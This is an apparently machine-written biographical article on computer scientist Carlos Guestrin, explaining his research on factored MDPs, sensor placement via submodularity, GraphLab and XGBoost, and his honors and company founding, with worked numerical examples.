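# Carlos Guestrin's career in machine learning, from doctoral research at Stanford to directing its AI laboratory

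## Education and doctoral research at Stanford, to 2003

Carlos Guestrin is a computer scientist who works on machine learning. He was born in Argentina and grew up in Brazil. He has been a professor at three American universities and co-founded Turi, a company that Apple bought in 2016. He has directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) since February 2025.

| Institution | Title | Years |
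|---|---|---|
| Intel's research laboratory, Berkeley | Researcher | until 2004 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Faculty member, later Finmeccanica Associate Professor | 2004–2012 |
| University of Washington | Amazon Professor of Machine Learning | 2012–2021 |
| Turi (earlier GraphLab Inc., then Dato) | Co-founder | until the sale in 2016 |
| Apple | Senior Director of Machine Learning and AI | from 2016 |
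| Stanford University | Professor of Computer Science, now Fortinet Founders Professor | since 2021 |
| SAIL | Director | since February 2025 |

Guestrin's professorial titles and his title at Apple are as given on his Stanford University profile page, *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*. The information about his time at Intel comes from *Newsmaker* (2010), a short portrait in the Tribune-Review newspaper.

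Much of his work combines machine learning models with graphs. A machine learning model is a program whose behavior is fitted to data, used to make predictions or decisions. A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). Researchers use graphs to record which quantities directly affect others.

### Education

Guestrin first studied mechatronics engineering at the Polytechnic School of the University of São Paulo. The Tribune-Review dates the degree to 1998 and calls it mechanical engineering, a related field. In 1996 the roboticists Eric Krotkov and Fabio Cozman invited him to Carnegie Mellon. The three later published on robot vision, and Guestrin's list of early papers in *Publications* includes papers on stabilizing video from a moving camera and estimating a planetary rover's position from its camera images.

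He credits that invitation with bringing him to Stanford, where he spent five years under Daphne Koller, a specialist in using graphs to reason about probabilities. His doctoral thesis of August 2003, *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments*, is about how to choose a long sequence of actions when chance partly decides what each action does. In a talk at Princeton that March, *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin (2003) gave teams of robots, network routing and supply chains as examples. For most of the thesis he assumes that the workings of the system are known, so the programs compute a plan without learning from data. Like his later work, the thesis uses graphs to make a huge computation small.

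### Markov decision processes

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards R(x, a) for taking action a in state x, and probabilities P(x′ | x, a) of moving from x to x′ after that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

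A policy names an action for every state. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward that someone who follows it from there can expect. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(x) = maxₐ [ R(x, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) V*(x′) ]

Anyone who knows V* can act optimally by looking one step ahead and taking the action that attains the maximum.

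The core of the thesis's method for handling large numbers of states appeared in a journal article, *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2003), which Guestrin wrote with Koller, Ronald Parr of Duke University and Shobha Venkataraman of Carnegie Mellon. The article's running example is a computer network whose machines are arranged in a ring. Each machine is either up or down, and a failed machine makes the next one more likely to fail. At each step, the administrator earns a reward for every working machine and may reboot at most one.

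With 30 machines there are 31 actions and 2³⁰ states, about 1.07 billion. A table of V* needs one number for each state, and a table of transition probabilities needs 2⁶⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸, for each action. Each additional machine doubles the number of states. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, and the four researchers judged an explicit value table infeasible beyond about ten machines.

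### From a billion states to 31 weights

The remedy begins with the transition probabilities. What happens to a machine depends only on its own condition, on the condition of the machine before it in the ring, and on whether the administrator reboots it. A rebooted machine is certain to work at the next step. For the rest, the article uses these chances:

| Chance of working at the next step | Preceding machine up | Preceding machine down |
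|---|---|---|
| Machine now up | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Machine now down | 0.0475 | 0.0238 |

Thirty copies of this small table replace the 2⁶⁰ entries, because the probability of any complete next state is a product of thirty factors, one for each machine. The graph for this product has one vertex for each machine now and one for each machine a step later, with edges from causes to direct effects. It is called a dynamic Bayesian network, and an MDP in this form is called a factored MDP. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proposed the representation in 1995.

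Unfortunately the value function need not break up in the same way. A failure in machine 1 endangers machine 2 at the next step and machine 3 the step after, so in the long run every machine bears on every other. Koller (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, a paper with Parr, had therefore used an approximation: a weighted sum of local functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. The simplest choice for the ring is a constant plus one function hᵢ per machine, equal to 1 if machine i is up and 0 if it is down:

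V(x) ≈ w₀ + w₁h₁(x) + … + w₃₀h₃₀(x)

There are now 31 unknown weights instead of a billion unknown values. The weight w₅ estimates how much having machine 5 running adds to future reward.

A linear program can find the weights. Such a program minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves large ones. Following an idea that Schweitzer and Seidmann published in 1985, the program requires, for every state x and every action a, that

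V(x) ≥ R(x, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)

and makes V as small as it can on average within those limits. Any function that meets all the inequalities lies on or above V*, so pushing it down brings it closer to V*.

If all states count equally, the quantity to minimize for the ring is w₀ + ½(w₁ + … + w₃₀), since each machine is up in half of the states. The sum over next states is also easy to compute. The expected next value of h₅ is the chance that machine 5 will be working, and the table gives that chance from machines 4 and 5 alone. The difficulty is that each pair of state and action adds an inequality, which makes 33.3 billion inequalities for 31 unknowns.

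### Compressing the constraints

The article's main contribution is its method for handling the inequalities. For a given action, they all hold exactly when the right-hand side minus the left-hand side has a maximum of at most zero over all states. That difference is a sum of small terms, each involving one machine or two neighbors. Variable elimination, a technique familiar from Bayesian networks, finds the maximum of such a sum by removing one variable at a time.

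Machine 30 shares terms only with machines 29 and 1. For each of the four combinations of those two machines' states, the algorithm computes the most that the terms containing machine 30 can add. It stores the four results as a new function of machines 29 and 1, which eliminates machine 30. Machine 29 now shares terms only with machines 28 and 1, so it can be eliminated next, and the process continues around the ring until a single number remains. No stored function depends on more than two machines. In a four-variable example, Guestrin and colleagues count 23 arithmetic operations with this method, compared with 63 when listing every state.

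But the weights are still unknown, so these maxima can't be computed in advance. The article's solution is to write the elimination into the linear program itself. Each stored value becomes an extra unknown, and two inequalities force it to be at least as large as the sum with machine 30 up and the sum with machine 30 down. There are eight inequalities for each machine removed, with fewer for the last two machines, and 231 per action for the ring of 30.

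In his thesis, Guestrin counts 12n² + 5n − 8 constraints in the compressed program for a ring of n machines, including the equations that tie the extra unknowns to the weights. The explicit version has (n + 1)2ⁿ. For 30 machines, that is 10,942 constraints instead of 33.3 billion. For four machines the compressed program is larger, with 204 constraints against 80, and it is smaller only for rings of seven or more.

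The researchers proved that the two programs allow the same sets of weights, so the compression adds no error beyond what comes from writing the value as a sum of local functions.

Using the weights to choose which machine to reboot takes little computation. Rebooting a machine raises its chance of working by about 0.98 if it and its predecessor are both down, by 0.95 if only it is down, and by just 0.05 if both are up. The gain from a reboot is that increase times the machine's weight, discounted by one step, so the administrator only needs to compare thirty such products.

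The article's second algorithm, approximate policy iteration, starts from some policy, estimates its value with local functions, moves to the policy that is best under that estimate, and repeats. Koller and Parr had fitted the weights by least squares, although the usual error bounds for MDPs concern the largest error at any state. The 2003 version minimizes that largest error directly, using a linear program that the same elimination compresses. If the procedure converges with a largest one-step error of β, its policy falls short of the best one by at most 2γβ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, this bound is 38β, which is weak unless β is small. The method also requires that each action affect only a few variables, which the plain linear program does not.

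### Experiments and limits

Guestrin and colleagues tested policy iteration on rings, stars and other network shapes, using a 359 MHz Sun workstation with 256 MB of memory. Running time grew polynomially with the number of machines, n. For the one-way ring it rose roughly as (n·|A|)^1.5, where |A| is the number of actions, n + 1, so it grew at close to the cube of n. Going from 15 machines to 30 would therefore multiply the time by about eight, while the number of states grows 32,768-fold. The largest problems in the article had more than 10⁴⁰ states, about as many as a network of 133 machines that are each either up or down.

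The team could compute the true V* only for networks of up to ten machines, where the policies were closer to optimal than the value estimates they were based on. On a star with one server and up to six clients, the estimated values were off by 12%, but the resulting policy performed as well as the optimal one. On a ring of eight, with local functions for neighboring pairs as well as single machines, the values were off by about 10% and the policy fell 6% short of optimal. Least squares did somewhat worse on the same ring, with a value error of 12% and a policy loss of 9%. For large networks, the researchers had only a computed bound on the error. The bound rose slowly with network size, which is encouraging but only indirect evidence of the policies' quality.

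The simpler of the two algorithms, which solved a single linear program, worked better in practice. Policy iteration tended to find slightly better policies from the same local functions, but the linear program was so much faster that it could use functions of three consecutive machines and still finish sooner, with a better policy.

The team also compared the linear program with Apricodd, a planner that stores the value function as a branching diagram with one value per leaf. On a problem that suits such diagrams, both found the same policy and Apricodd was faster. On another, where V* takes exponentially many different values, Apricodd's running time grew sharply, while the linear program found an optimal policy in polynomial time. On a more elaborate network problem, in which reboots also kill running jobs, the two planners produced similar results up to four or five machines. Beyond that,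 Apricodd became slower and its policies worse. The team had tuned Apricodd with help from two of its developers, so the comparison looks fair, though the researchers picked test problems that they believed had the structure their method exploits.

That structure is the main limit. The compressed program grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that elimination must handle together (the "induced width" of the graph). In a ring, this group stays small. If every machine can influence one central machine, the group includes the whole network and the basic method becomes exponential again. The article partly solves this with a rule-based version, which saves work when only one of the many possible influences is active at a time. The article acknowledges that some practical problems will still have too large a width.

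The other limit is that a person has to choose the local functions. For example, a sum of single-machine functions cannot express that a running machine is worth less when its predecessor has failed, but a sum of functions of pairs can. The article gives rules of thumb, such as adding a function for each pair of variables joined by an edge, but no general procedure. Apricodd has trouble with large networks, but it builds its representation automatically. The linear program also has no general guarantee on the quality of the policy it produces.

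### Many decision makers

The program also needs a block of constraints for every action. This is manageable with 31 actions, but if each of the 30 machines had its own administrator, who could choose whether to reboot it, there would be 2³⁰ joint actions as well as 2³⁰ states. The second half of the thesis covers this case for agents who share a single goal. Guestrin treats each agent's choice as another variable and eliminates it in the same way. The agents can do this themselves by passing messages, and each needs to communicate with only a few others.

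In another part of his doctoral research, Guestrin computed value functions for classes of objects, such as a type of machine or soldier, from a few small examples, then applied them to new situations without replanning. He tested this on computer networks and on Freecraft, a strategy game in which peasants gather resources and footmen fight.

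## Research and honors at Carnegie Mellon, 2003 to 2012

Guestrin's thesis on planning earned him a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon, but he first spent a year at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. In *Alumnus algorithms frugal with resources yet have wealth of applications*, a Stanford Engineering interview from autumn 2008, he explained that his thesis was mostly theory and he wanted to work on real applications. The Berkeley laboratory built and deployed small wireless sensors, and some of its researchers were planning to put them in a redwood forest to study its microclimates. Guestrin asked how they would decide where to put the sensors, and they said they would more or less use intuition. He told The Washington Times (2008) that he had expected to spend a month helping them but was still working on the problem four years later.

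The general question is which few measurements tell you the most. It matters because sensors cost money and each reading drains a battery.

Guestrin joined Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor in 2004 and stayed until 2012. In the spring of 2009, he and an art professor taught a class in which students built installations that learn. He was an assistant professor that summer, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Presidential Early Career Award*, and an associate professor by January 2010. He held the Finmeccanica Chair, which the School of Computer Science gives to outstanding young faculty, for 2009–2011. The GraphLab software also began at Carnegie Mellon.

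### Reading a sensor only when necessary

The first major result came from Guestrin's year at Intel. *Model-Driven Data Acquisition in Sensor Networks*, by Deshpande, Guestrin and colleagues, presented a prototype called BBQ and won the best paper award at VLDB, a large database conference, in August 2004.

A BBQ user might ask for the temperature at eight sensors, to within 0.1 °C and with 95% confidence. The system holds a probability distribution over all the sensors' readings, fitted to past data. It uses this to compute an expected temperature for each sensor and the probability that the true value is within 0.1 °C of it. If the probabilities are high enough, BBQ returns the expected values without contacting the network. Otherwise it reads a few sensors, updates the distribution and answers.

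The distribution is a multivariate Gaussian, the extension of the bell curve to many quantities at once. It consists of a mean for each reading and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. If sensor X has variance σ²_X, sensor Y has variance σ²_Y and their covariance is σ_XY, then reading X reduces the variance of Y to

σ²_Y − σ²_XY / σ²_X

Suppose that both temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C and that their correlation is 0.97. Before any reading, the chance that Y lies within 0.5 °C of its expected value is 38%. Reading X shrinks the standard deviation of Y to 0.24 °C and raises that chance to 96%, so BBQ can answer a 95% query about Y without reading Y. The new standard deviation doesn't depend on the value of X, so for queries of this kind BBQ can work out how much a reading will help before it spends any energy.

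BBQ can also substitute one kind of measurement for another. It can estimate temperature from a battery's voltage, because the two are related, and reading the voltage takes 0.00009 millijoules, compared with 0.5 for the temperature sensor. As time passes, BBQ increases the uncertainty of its estimates again, using a different model of change for each hour of the day.

Finding the set of readings that gives the required confidence with the fewest resources is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is both exact and fast on every case probably doesn't exist. The team therefore used a greedy method. It repeatedly adds the reading with the highest ratio of expected confidence to resources used, including the radio messages needed to fetch it, and never removes a reading. It stops when the confidence is high enough.

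Deshpande and colleagues tested BBQ by replaying recorded data. The first set came from 11 sensors in a single redwood at Berkeley's botanical garden, with 83,000 readings over a month. When the user accepted errors of 0.5 °C at 95% confidence, the energy per query fell from 5.4 joules to less than 0.15, which the team described as a factor of 40. Fewer than 5% of the answers were outside the tolerance. For tolerances below 0.1 °C, BBQ had to read every sensor. The second set came from 54 sensors in the Intel laboratory, where temperatures were harder to predict than outdoors because people kept switching the air conditioning on and off.

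The saving depends on the model being right. BBQ will not promptly detect a single sensor that departs from its usual pattern, since it may not be reading that sensor, and a model trained in one season may fail in another. According to *Data-Driven Processing in Sensor Networks*, ecologists wanted all the data because a poor model might skip the readings that would show how to improve it. One of them remarked that "in environmental monitoring the model is never correct." Chu, Deshpande and colleagues (2006), three of whom had helped develop BBQ, also wrote in *Approximate Data Collection in Sensor Networks using Probabilistic Models* that early users of sensor networks typically wanted complete dumps of the readings.

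### Choosing places for sensors

BBQ works with sensors whose positions are already fixed. At Carnegie Mellon, Guestrin and Andreas Krause, a doctoral student who graduated in 2008, worked on the redwood question of where to put the sensors.

In a simplified example, a building has ten rooms in a row and four possible sensor sites, each of which covers certain rooms. The value F of a set of sites is the number of rooms that at least one of them covers.

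| Site | Rooms covered | Rooms gained if chosen first | Rooms gained after A | Rooms gained after A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–8 | 6 | – | – |
| B | 1–5 | 5 | 2 | – |
| C | 6–10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gains never rise from left to right, because the more rooms are already covered, the fewer a new sensor can add. This property is called submodularity. Formally, F is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T and every site y outside T,

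F(S ∪ {y}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {y}) − F(T)

F is also monotone here, meaning that an extra sensor never lowers the value.

With money for two sensors, the greedy method picks A first and then B or C, covering eight rooms, while the best choice, B and C, covers all ten. The greedy method can therefore miss the optimum. But the mathematicians Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that its set of k sensors achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value for k sensors if F is submodular and monotone and the empty set has value zero.

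The guarantee holds because each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current value and the best one. Adding all k sensors of the best set would close the gap. By submodularity, each of these sensors adds at least as much value alone as it does after the others, so their separate gains add up to at least the gap. At least one of them therefore closes 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, a fraction that is always less than 1/e. For two sensors the fraction is a quarter, so the guarantee is 75%, and the example reached 80%.

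Guestrin said in Popular Science's *The Information Wrangler* (2008) that however clever the algorithm, "you can't get much better than this." The magazine took this to mean that the method was near-perfect, but a guarantee of 63% doesn't justify that claim. His remark does have support from a theorem in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause, 2012), a paper he co-wrote that first appeared in 2005. The theorem shows that no efficient algorithm for a related problem of choosing observations can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

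### Sensors that inform about their surroundings

A real thermometer helps predict the temperature at some nearby places more than others, rather than covering a neat block of rooms, and two thermometers together may allow a prediction that neither allows alone. In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, a 2005 conference paper, Guestrin, Krause and Singh therefore replaced coverage with a statistical model, the Gaussian process, which extends BBQ's distribution to every point in a space, including points without a sensor. As before, the uncertainty left after a reading doesn't depend on the value read, so the researchers can compare placements before installing the sensors, though they need data from a pilot installation or expert knowledge to fit the model.

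The usual method placed each new sensor where the model was most uncertain. In technical terms, it sought sensors with the highest joint entropy, a measure of uncertainty that rises with the variance. This tends to push sensors to the edges of the area, where part of what they measure concerns the space outside. The three researchers instead maximized mutual information, the amount by which the sensors reduce uncertainty about all the places that have none:

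F(A) = H(V∖A) − H(V∖A | A)

Here V is the set of all locations, A is the set with sensors, H is entropy, and the vertical bar means "given the readings at." The greedy step then favors a location that the existing sensors predict badly but the rest of the space would predict well, which is typical of a central spot. The conference paper presented the criterion as new. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008), the longer journal version, credited it to Caselton and Zidek, who had published it in 1984. Guestrin and his colleagues contributed the algorithm with a guarantee.

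Mutual information is submodular but not monotone. F is zero when every location has a sensor, because no other places remain to learn about. But the 1978 proof only requires F to keep rising for sets of up to 2k sensors. Guestrin and colleagues showed that on a sufficiently fine grid of locations, adding a sensor to a set of that size can lower F by at most a small amount ε. The guarantee becomes (1 − 1/e)(OPT − kε), where OPT is the best possible value.

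They tested the method on the Intel laboratory's 54 sensors, fitting the model to five days of temperatures and predicting the next two. As the number of chosen sensors grew, those chosen by mutual information predicted the other temperatures better than those chosen by entropy. The same held for daily rainfall in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon between 1949 and 1994, where the entropy method often needed several more sensors to predict as well. The greedy method also beat the best of a hundred random placements. Random placements that the team improved by repeatedly swapping pairs of locations were usually about as good as the greedy ones, and for sets of 12 sensors the best was slightly better. Swapping has no guarantee of its own, but the greedy result limits how far it can be from the optimum.

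Guestrin's group also used the approach to design a chair that recognizes its occupant's posture. The original design needed a pressure sensor costing about $16,000, and Guestrin told Stanford Engineering that the group's version made equally accurate predictions for about $100.

### Water pipes and blogs

The largest applications involved detecting things that spread. In a simulation contest sponsored by the Environmental Protection Agency, entrants placed sensors in a model of a city's water pipes to detect contamination quickly. Both Guestrin and Popular Science say that his team won. The network had about 12,000 possible sensor locations. The team's solution used 19 sensors at $14,000 each, the lowest price available, for a total of $266,000. Checking every way to choose 19 of the 12,000 locations would take about 10⁶⁰ evaluations, while the greedy method needs fewer than 228,000.

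While working on this, Guestrin, Krause and another student, Jure Leskovec, noticed that news spreads through blogs in much the same way. One blog posts a story, others link to it, and still others link to them. A good "sensor" is a blog that carries big stories early, so they scored each blog by how many others picked up its stories afterwards. Leskovec, Krause, Guestrin and colleagues (2007) addressed both problems in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, which won the best student paper award at KDD, a data mining conference. They showed that several natural goals, such as the chance of detecting an outbreak or the number of people spared from it, are submodular.

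Their blog data covered about 45,000 blogs from 2006. Choosing 100 of them by the plain greedy method takes about 4.5 million evaluations, because the method recomputes every remaining blog's gain after each choice. The paper's algorithm, CELF, avoids most of this work. Since gains can only shrink, a gain computed in an earlier round is an upper limit on the present one. CELF sorts the candidates by their old gains and recomputes the top one. If its new gain is at least as large as every other candidate's old gain, CELF selects it without recomputing the others.

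In the ten-room example, the old gains after choosing A are 5 for B, 5 for C and 1 for D. CELF recomputes the gains for B and C and finds that each is now 2. D can't add more than 1, so CELF doesn't recompute its gain in that round. The result is the same as with the plain greedy method. CELF saves much more time when there are tens of thousands of candidates. It took 23 seconds to choose 100 blogs, while the plain method took four and a half hours, about 700 times as long.

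Some blogs also have more posts to read than others. If a reader has a limited number of posts to spend, choosing blogs by gain alone can use up the limit on one long blog when many short ones would have gained more in total. Choosing by gain per post can fail too. With a limit of 10 posts, it picks a blog with 1 post and a gain of 2 over one with 10 posts and a gain of 10, and then has no room for the second. CELF runs both versions and keeps the better result, which is always worth at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the optimum. An earlier method by Krause and Guestrin guarantees the full 63% in this setting but needs far more computation.

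Such guarantees describe the worst case, but submodularity also limits how far a particular answer can be from the best one. The value of the best set of k sensors can't exceed the current set's value plus the k largest gains still available. After A and B in the example, those gains are 2 and 0, so no pair of sites can cover more than ten rooms, and the greedy pair must reach at least 80% of the best value. This check works on a selection made by any method. In the blog tests, CELF's choices did better than simple rules such as picking the blogs with the most posts or the most links. The political blog Instapundit came first on the published list.

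### Honors

Guestrin received most of his personal honors in these years. In October 2008, Popular Science named him to its "Brilliant 10" list of young scientists for his work on sensors and blogs. He also received the Office of Naval Research's Young Investigator Award that year.

In 2009, Guestrin shared the Computers and Thought Award with Andrew Ng of Stanford. The trustees of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) give the award to outstanding young scientists in the field, and Koller had won it in 2001. IJCAI (2009) cited Guestrin's contributions to machine learning, reasoning with probabilities and intelligent sensor networks.

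On July 9, 2009, President Obama named Guestrin one of 100 recipients of the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honor for researchers at that stage. According to the White House's *President Honors Outstanding Early-Career Scientists* (2009), winners are chosen for innovative research and community service and receive a research grant of up to five years. The Department of Defense had nominated Guestrin for his work on picking out the important information in complex systems, the Tribune-Review reported. The White House announced a ceremony for that fall, but the winners did not go to the White House until January 13, 2010, which is why some lists give 2010 as the award year.

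He also received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, a Sloan Fellowship and an IBM Faculty Fellowship. The National Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 2024.

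## GraphLab, Turi and Apple, 2009 to 2021

Guestrin started GraphLab at Carnegie Mellon in 2009, while also working on sensors and blogs. GraphLab is open-source software that runs machine learning on many processors at once. By then manufacturers were adding processors to computers rather than making each one much faster, so programs that do one thing at a time gained little from new hardware. But splitting the work is difficult because two processors may change the same number at the same moment. GraphLab handles this coordination, so researchers can write their programs as if for a single processor.

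### Why MapReduce fitted poorly

The common tool for large jobs was MapReduce, a method for processing data in batches. The programmer writes two functions, Map and Reduce. Map processes each item separately, for example by counting the words on one web page, so many machines can run it without communicating. Reduce then combines the results, such as by adding up the counts from all the pages. Hadoop is a widely used open-source version of MapReduce.

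Many machine learning methods do not split up this way. PageRank, which scores web pages by their links, gives a page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it. Each score depends on others, so a program has to start with guesses and recompute them until they settle. Low, Bickson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *GraphLab* that MapReduce has no built-in way to repeat a computation or to keep data in place between rounds.

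MapReduce also makes many copies of data. *Distributed GraphLab* (Low, Bickson and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a program that recommends films. If a user has rated 100 films, Map must send out that user's data 100 times, once for each film. In a larger task that involved sorting phrases by meaning, Hadoop wrote over 100 gigabytes between Map and Reduce.

Recomputing every score in every round also wastes work, since some scores settle much sooner than others. When the team ran PageRank and updated only the pages whose scores had not yet settled, most pages needed a single update and only about 3% needed more than ten.

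### How GraphLab works

A GraphLab program stores its data on a graph. For PageRank, for example, each vertex represents a web page and holds its current score, and each edge represents a link. The programmer writes an update function, which the software runs on one vertex at a time. The function can access only that vertex, its edges and the vertices at their other ends. A scheduler keeps a list of vertices waiting for an update.

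The PageRank update in GraphLab is

R(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 Σᵤ R(u) / L(u)

where the sum covers every page u that links to v, and L(u) is the number of links on page u. Suppose that three pages link to v:

| Linking page | Score | Links on the page | Contribution to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 10 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, so the new score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.1 = 1.085. If the old score was 1.0 and the programmer has set a threshold of 0.05, the change of 0.085 exceeds the threshold, and the function puts every page that v links to on the scheduler's list. If B's score later rises to 0.9, another update raises v's score to 1.1275. This change of 0.0425 is below the threshold, so the function adds nothing to the list. The program stops when the list is empty.

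Each update uses the latest scores available, rather than those from the end of the previous round. This often reduces the number of updates needed, and fast machines don't have to wait for the slowest one to finish a round. The programmer can also have the scheduler update the vertices with the largest expected changes first.

Because neighborhoods overlap, GraphLab offers three consistency rules for updates that run at the same time. Under full consistency, no other update may read or change anything in the vertex's neighborhood. Edge consistency protects only the vertex and its edges, so any two vertices without an edge between them can update together. Vertex consistency only prevents two simultaneous updates of the same vertex. PageRank needs edge consistency because each update reads the neighbors' scores but changes only its own vertex's score. With the right rule for the program,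 a parallel run always gives the same result as running the updates one at a time in some order.

Stricter consistency rules leave less room for parallel work. In one test, Low and colleagues used the words in 30,000 financial reports to predict how much companies' share prices would fluctuate. Under full consistency, sixteen processors were four times as fast as one on a version of the data with few links, but only twice as fast on a denser one. Vertex consistency allowed much larger speedups and increased the quantity the method minimizes by only 0.5%. The team could not explain why the method still worked under such a weak rule. The film recommender, however, became unstable when neighboring updates could interfere.

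The first version of GraphLab ran on a single computer with several processors. The 2012 version spread the graph over a cluster and had two ways to enforce the rules. One colored the vertices so that no two neighbors shared a color, then updated all the vertices of one color together. The other locked the relevant vertices before each update and requested many locks in advance, so that processors could do other work while waiting for the network.

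### How much faster it was

The 2010 paper compared GraphLab with Hadoop on a graph with 2 million vertices and 200 million edges. The task was to classify noun phrases, for example as names of countries or people, from the contexts in which they appear on the web. GraphLab completed three passes over the graph in less than 30 minutes on a computer with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Hadoop took about 7.5 hours for the same task on an average of 95 processors, according to figures that two colleagues gave the team.

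Low and colleagues attributed most of the gain to keeping the data in memory between passes. Some of Hadoop's overhead also comes from protecting against machine failures, which their version did not do. They reported that GraphLab took 8 hours on one processor, only slightly longer than Hadoop took on 95, so the gain reflects Hadoop's poor fit for the task as much as GraphLab's use of parallel processors.

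For the 2012 paper, the team rented up to 64 machines from Amazon, each with eight cores and 22 gigabytes of memory. On these machines, GraphLab was 20 to 60 times as fast as Hadoop and roughly matched programs that the researchers had written specially for each task with MPI, a lower-level tool for passing messages between machines. But the phrase task ran only three times as fast on 64 machines as on four, because it involved little calculation and a lot of communication.

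Graphs with a few very popular vertices were also hard to divide evenly among machines. One percent of the accounts in a Twitter graph touched nearly half of its edges, so whichever machine held a celebrity's account had far more work than the others. *PowerGraph* (Gonzalez, Low and colleagues, 2012) divided the edges among the machines instead of the vertices, so several machines could share the work for one heavily linked vertex. Each machine added up the contributions from its own edges, and one of them combined the subtotals and sent back the new value. On 64 machines with 512 cores in total, PowerGraph completed a round of PageRank on the Twitter graph in 3.6 seconds.

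Three years later, McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, asked whether such clusters were worth using. They compared published times for several systems with those of simple programs running on one core of a good laptop. GraphLab had taken 249 seconds on 128 cores to run 20 rounds of PageRank on the same Twitter graph, which had 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion links. The laptop took 300 seconds, or 110 after the researchers sorted the links into a better order and kept the data in memory. The sorting took 179 seconds but only had to be done once.

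The gap was larger for finding groups of connected accounts, which took GraphLab 242 seconds and the laptop 15. The laptop used a better algorithm that does not work by updating one vertex from its neighbors, so this is a criticism of GraphLab's basic design as well as its speed. McSherry and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons were not always fair, and PowerGraph, using 512 cores, did beat the laptop with 3.6 seconds per round against an average of 5.5. GraphLab was a large improvement on Hadoop for this kind of work, but a graph that fits on one computer may not need a cluster. Guestrin's group had also worked on processing graphs on one computer. GraphChi, which he co-wrote in 2012, ran GraphLab-style programs from the disk of a single PC and took 158 seconds per round on the Twitter graph.

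### The move to Washington

Guestrin moved to Seattle in August 2012 to join the University of Washington. Its computer science department (UW CSE) had announced his appointment that April in *Carlos Guestrin and Emily Fox join the University of Washington* (2012). Guestrin and Fox, a statistician, each received a new Amazon Professorship in Machine Learning.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, helped to recruit them. Hank Levy, the department's chair, later described this at a conference covered by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The department was competing with better-known universities such as Stanford and MIT, so it emailed Bezos for help. Within 24 hours he offered two $1 million endowments. He then spent half an hour with the two researchers, which Levy said helped to persuade them. A Wall Street Journal article quoted by UW CSE (2015) also mentioned the meeting but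 said the $2 million came from Amazon. Guestrin told the newspaper that the conversation soon turned technical, covering his work on large-scale machine learning and what it could do for Amazon.

### XGBoost

At Washington, Guestrin also worked on XGBoost, a program that learns to make predictions from tables of data. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) described how it combines many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about an example until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. XGBoost adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. For example, if it is predicting house prices, the trees so far might price each of four similar houses $10,000 too low. A new leaf for these houses could add the full $10,000, but XGBoost applies a penalty of γT + ½λΣw², where T is the number of leaves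 in the tree, w is the number at each leaf, and γ and λ set the strength of the penalty. If XGBoost is minimizing half the squared error and λ is 1, the best number for the leaf is the total error divided by one more than the number of houses, or 40,000/5 = $8,000. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit accidents in its training data. XGBoost gets much of its speed from the way it handles data. It sorts each column once and reuses the order for every tree, skips missing entries, and can read compressed data from several disks while it computes. On a million simulated particle collisions, XGBoost took 0.68 seconds per tree on a 16-core machine, while the popular library scikit-learn took 28.5 seconds and was no more accurate.

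Tianqi Chen, also at the University of Washington, is the paper's first author, which in computer science usually means the person who did most of the work. By the time the paper appeared, XGBoost was already popular in machine learning competitions. Of 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost and 11 used deep neural networks, with some using both. The grant from Guestrin's 2009 presidential award helped fund both XGBoost and GraphLab.

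### From GraphLab Inc. to Turi

Guestrin also wanted to turn GraphLab into a company. He told Xconomy that he was not certain open-source support alone could sustain the project (*Madrona, NEA Bet $6.75M on Seattle Big Data Analysis Startup GraphLab*, 2013). BigDATAwire's *Dato Aims to Unleash Machine Learning* (2015) says GraphLab Inc. was founded in May 2013, while Xconomy says "early 2013." His co-founders were Joseph Gonzalez, Danny Bickson, Haijie Gu and Yucheng Low, the four people who had written the PowerGraph paper with him.

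On May 14, 2013, GraphLab announced $6.75 million in funding, led by the investment firms Madrona Venture Group and NEA (GraphLab, 2013). Guestrin became chief executive and kept his professorship. The company started out in a university building for new businesses, and Levy joined its technical advisory board. Guestrin told GeekWire that his academic reputation had brought him "a combination of automatic credibility and skepticism" from investors.

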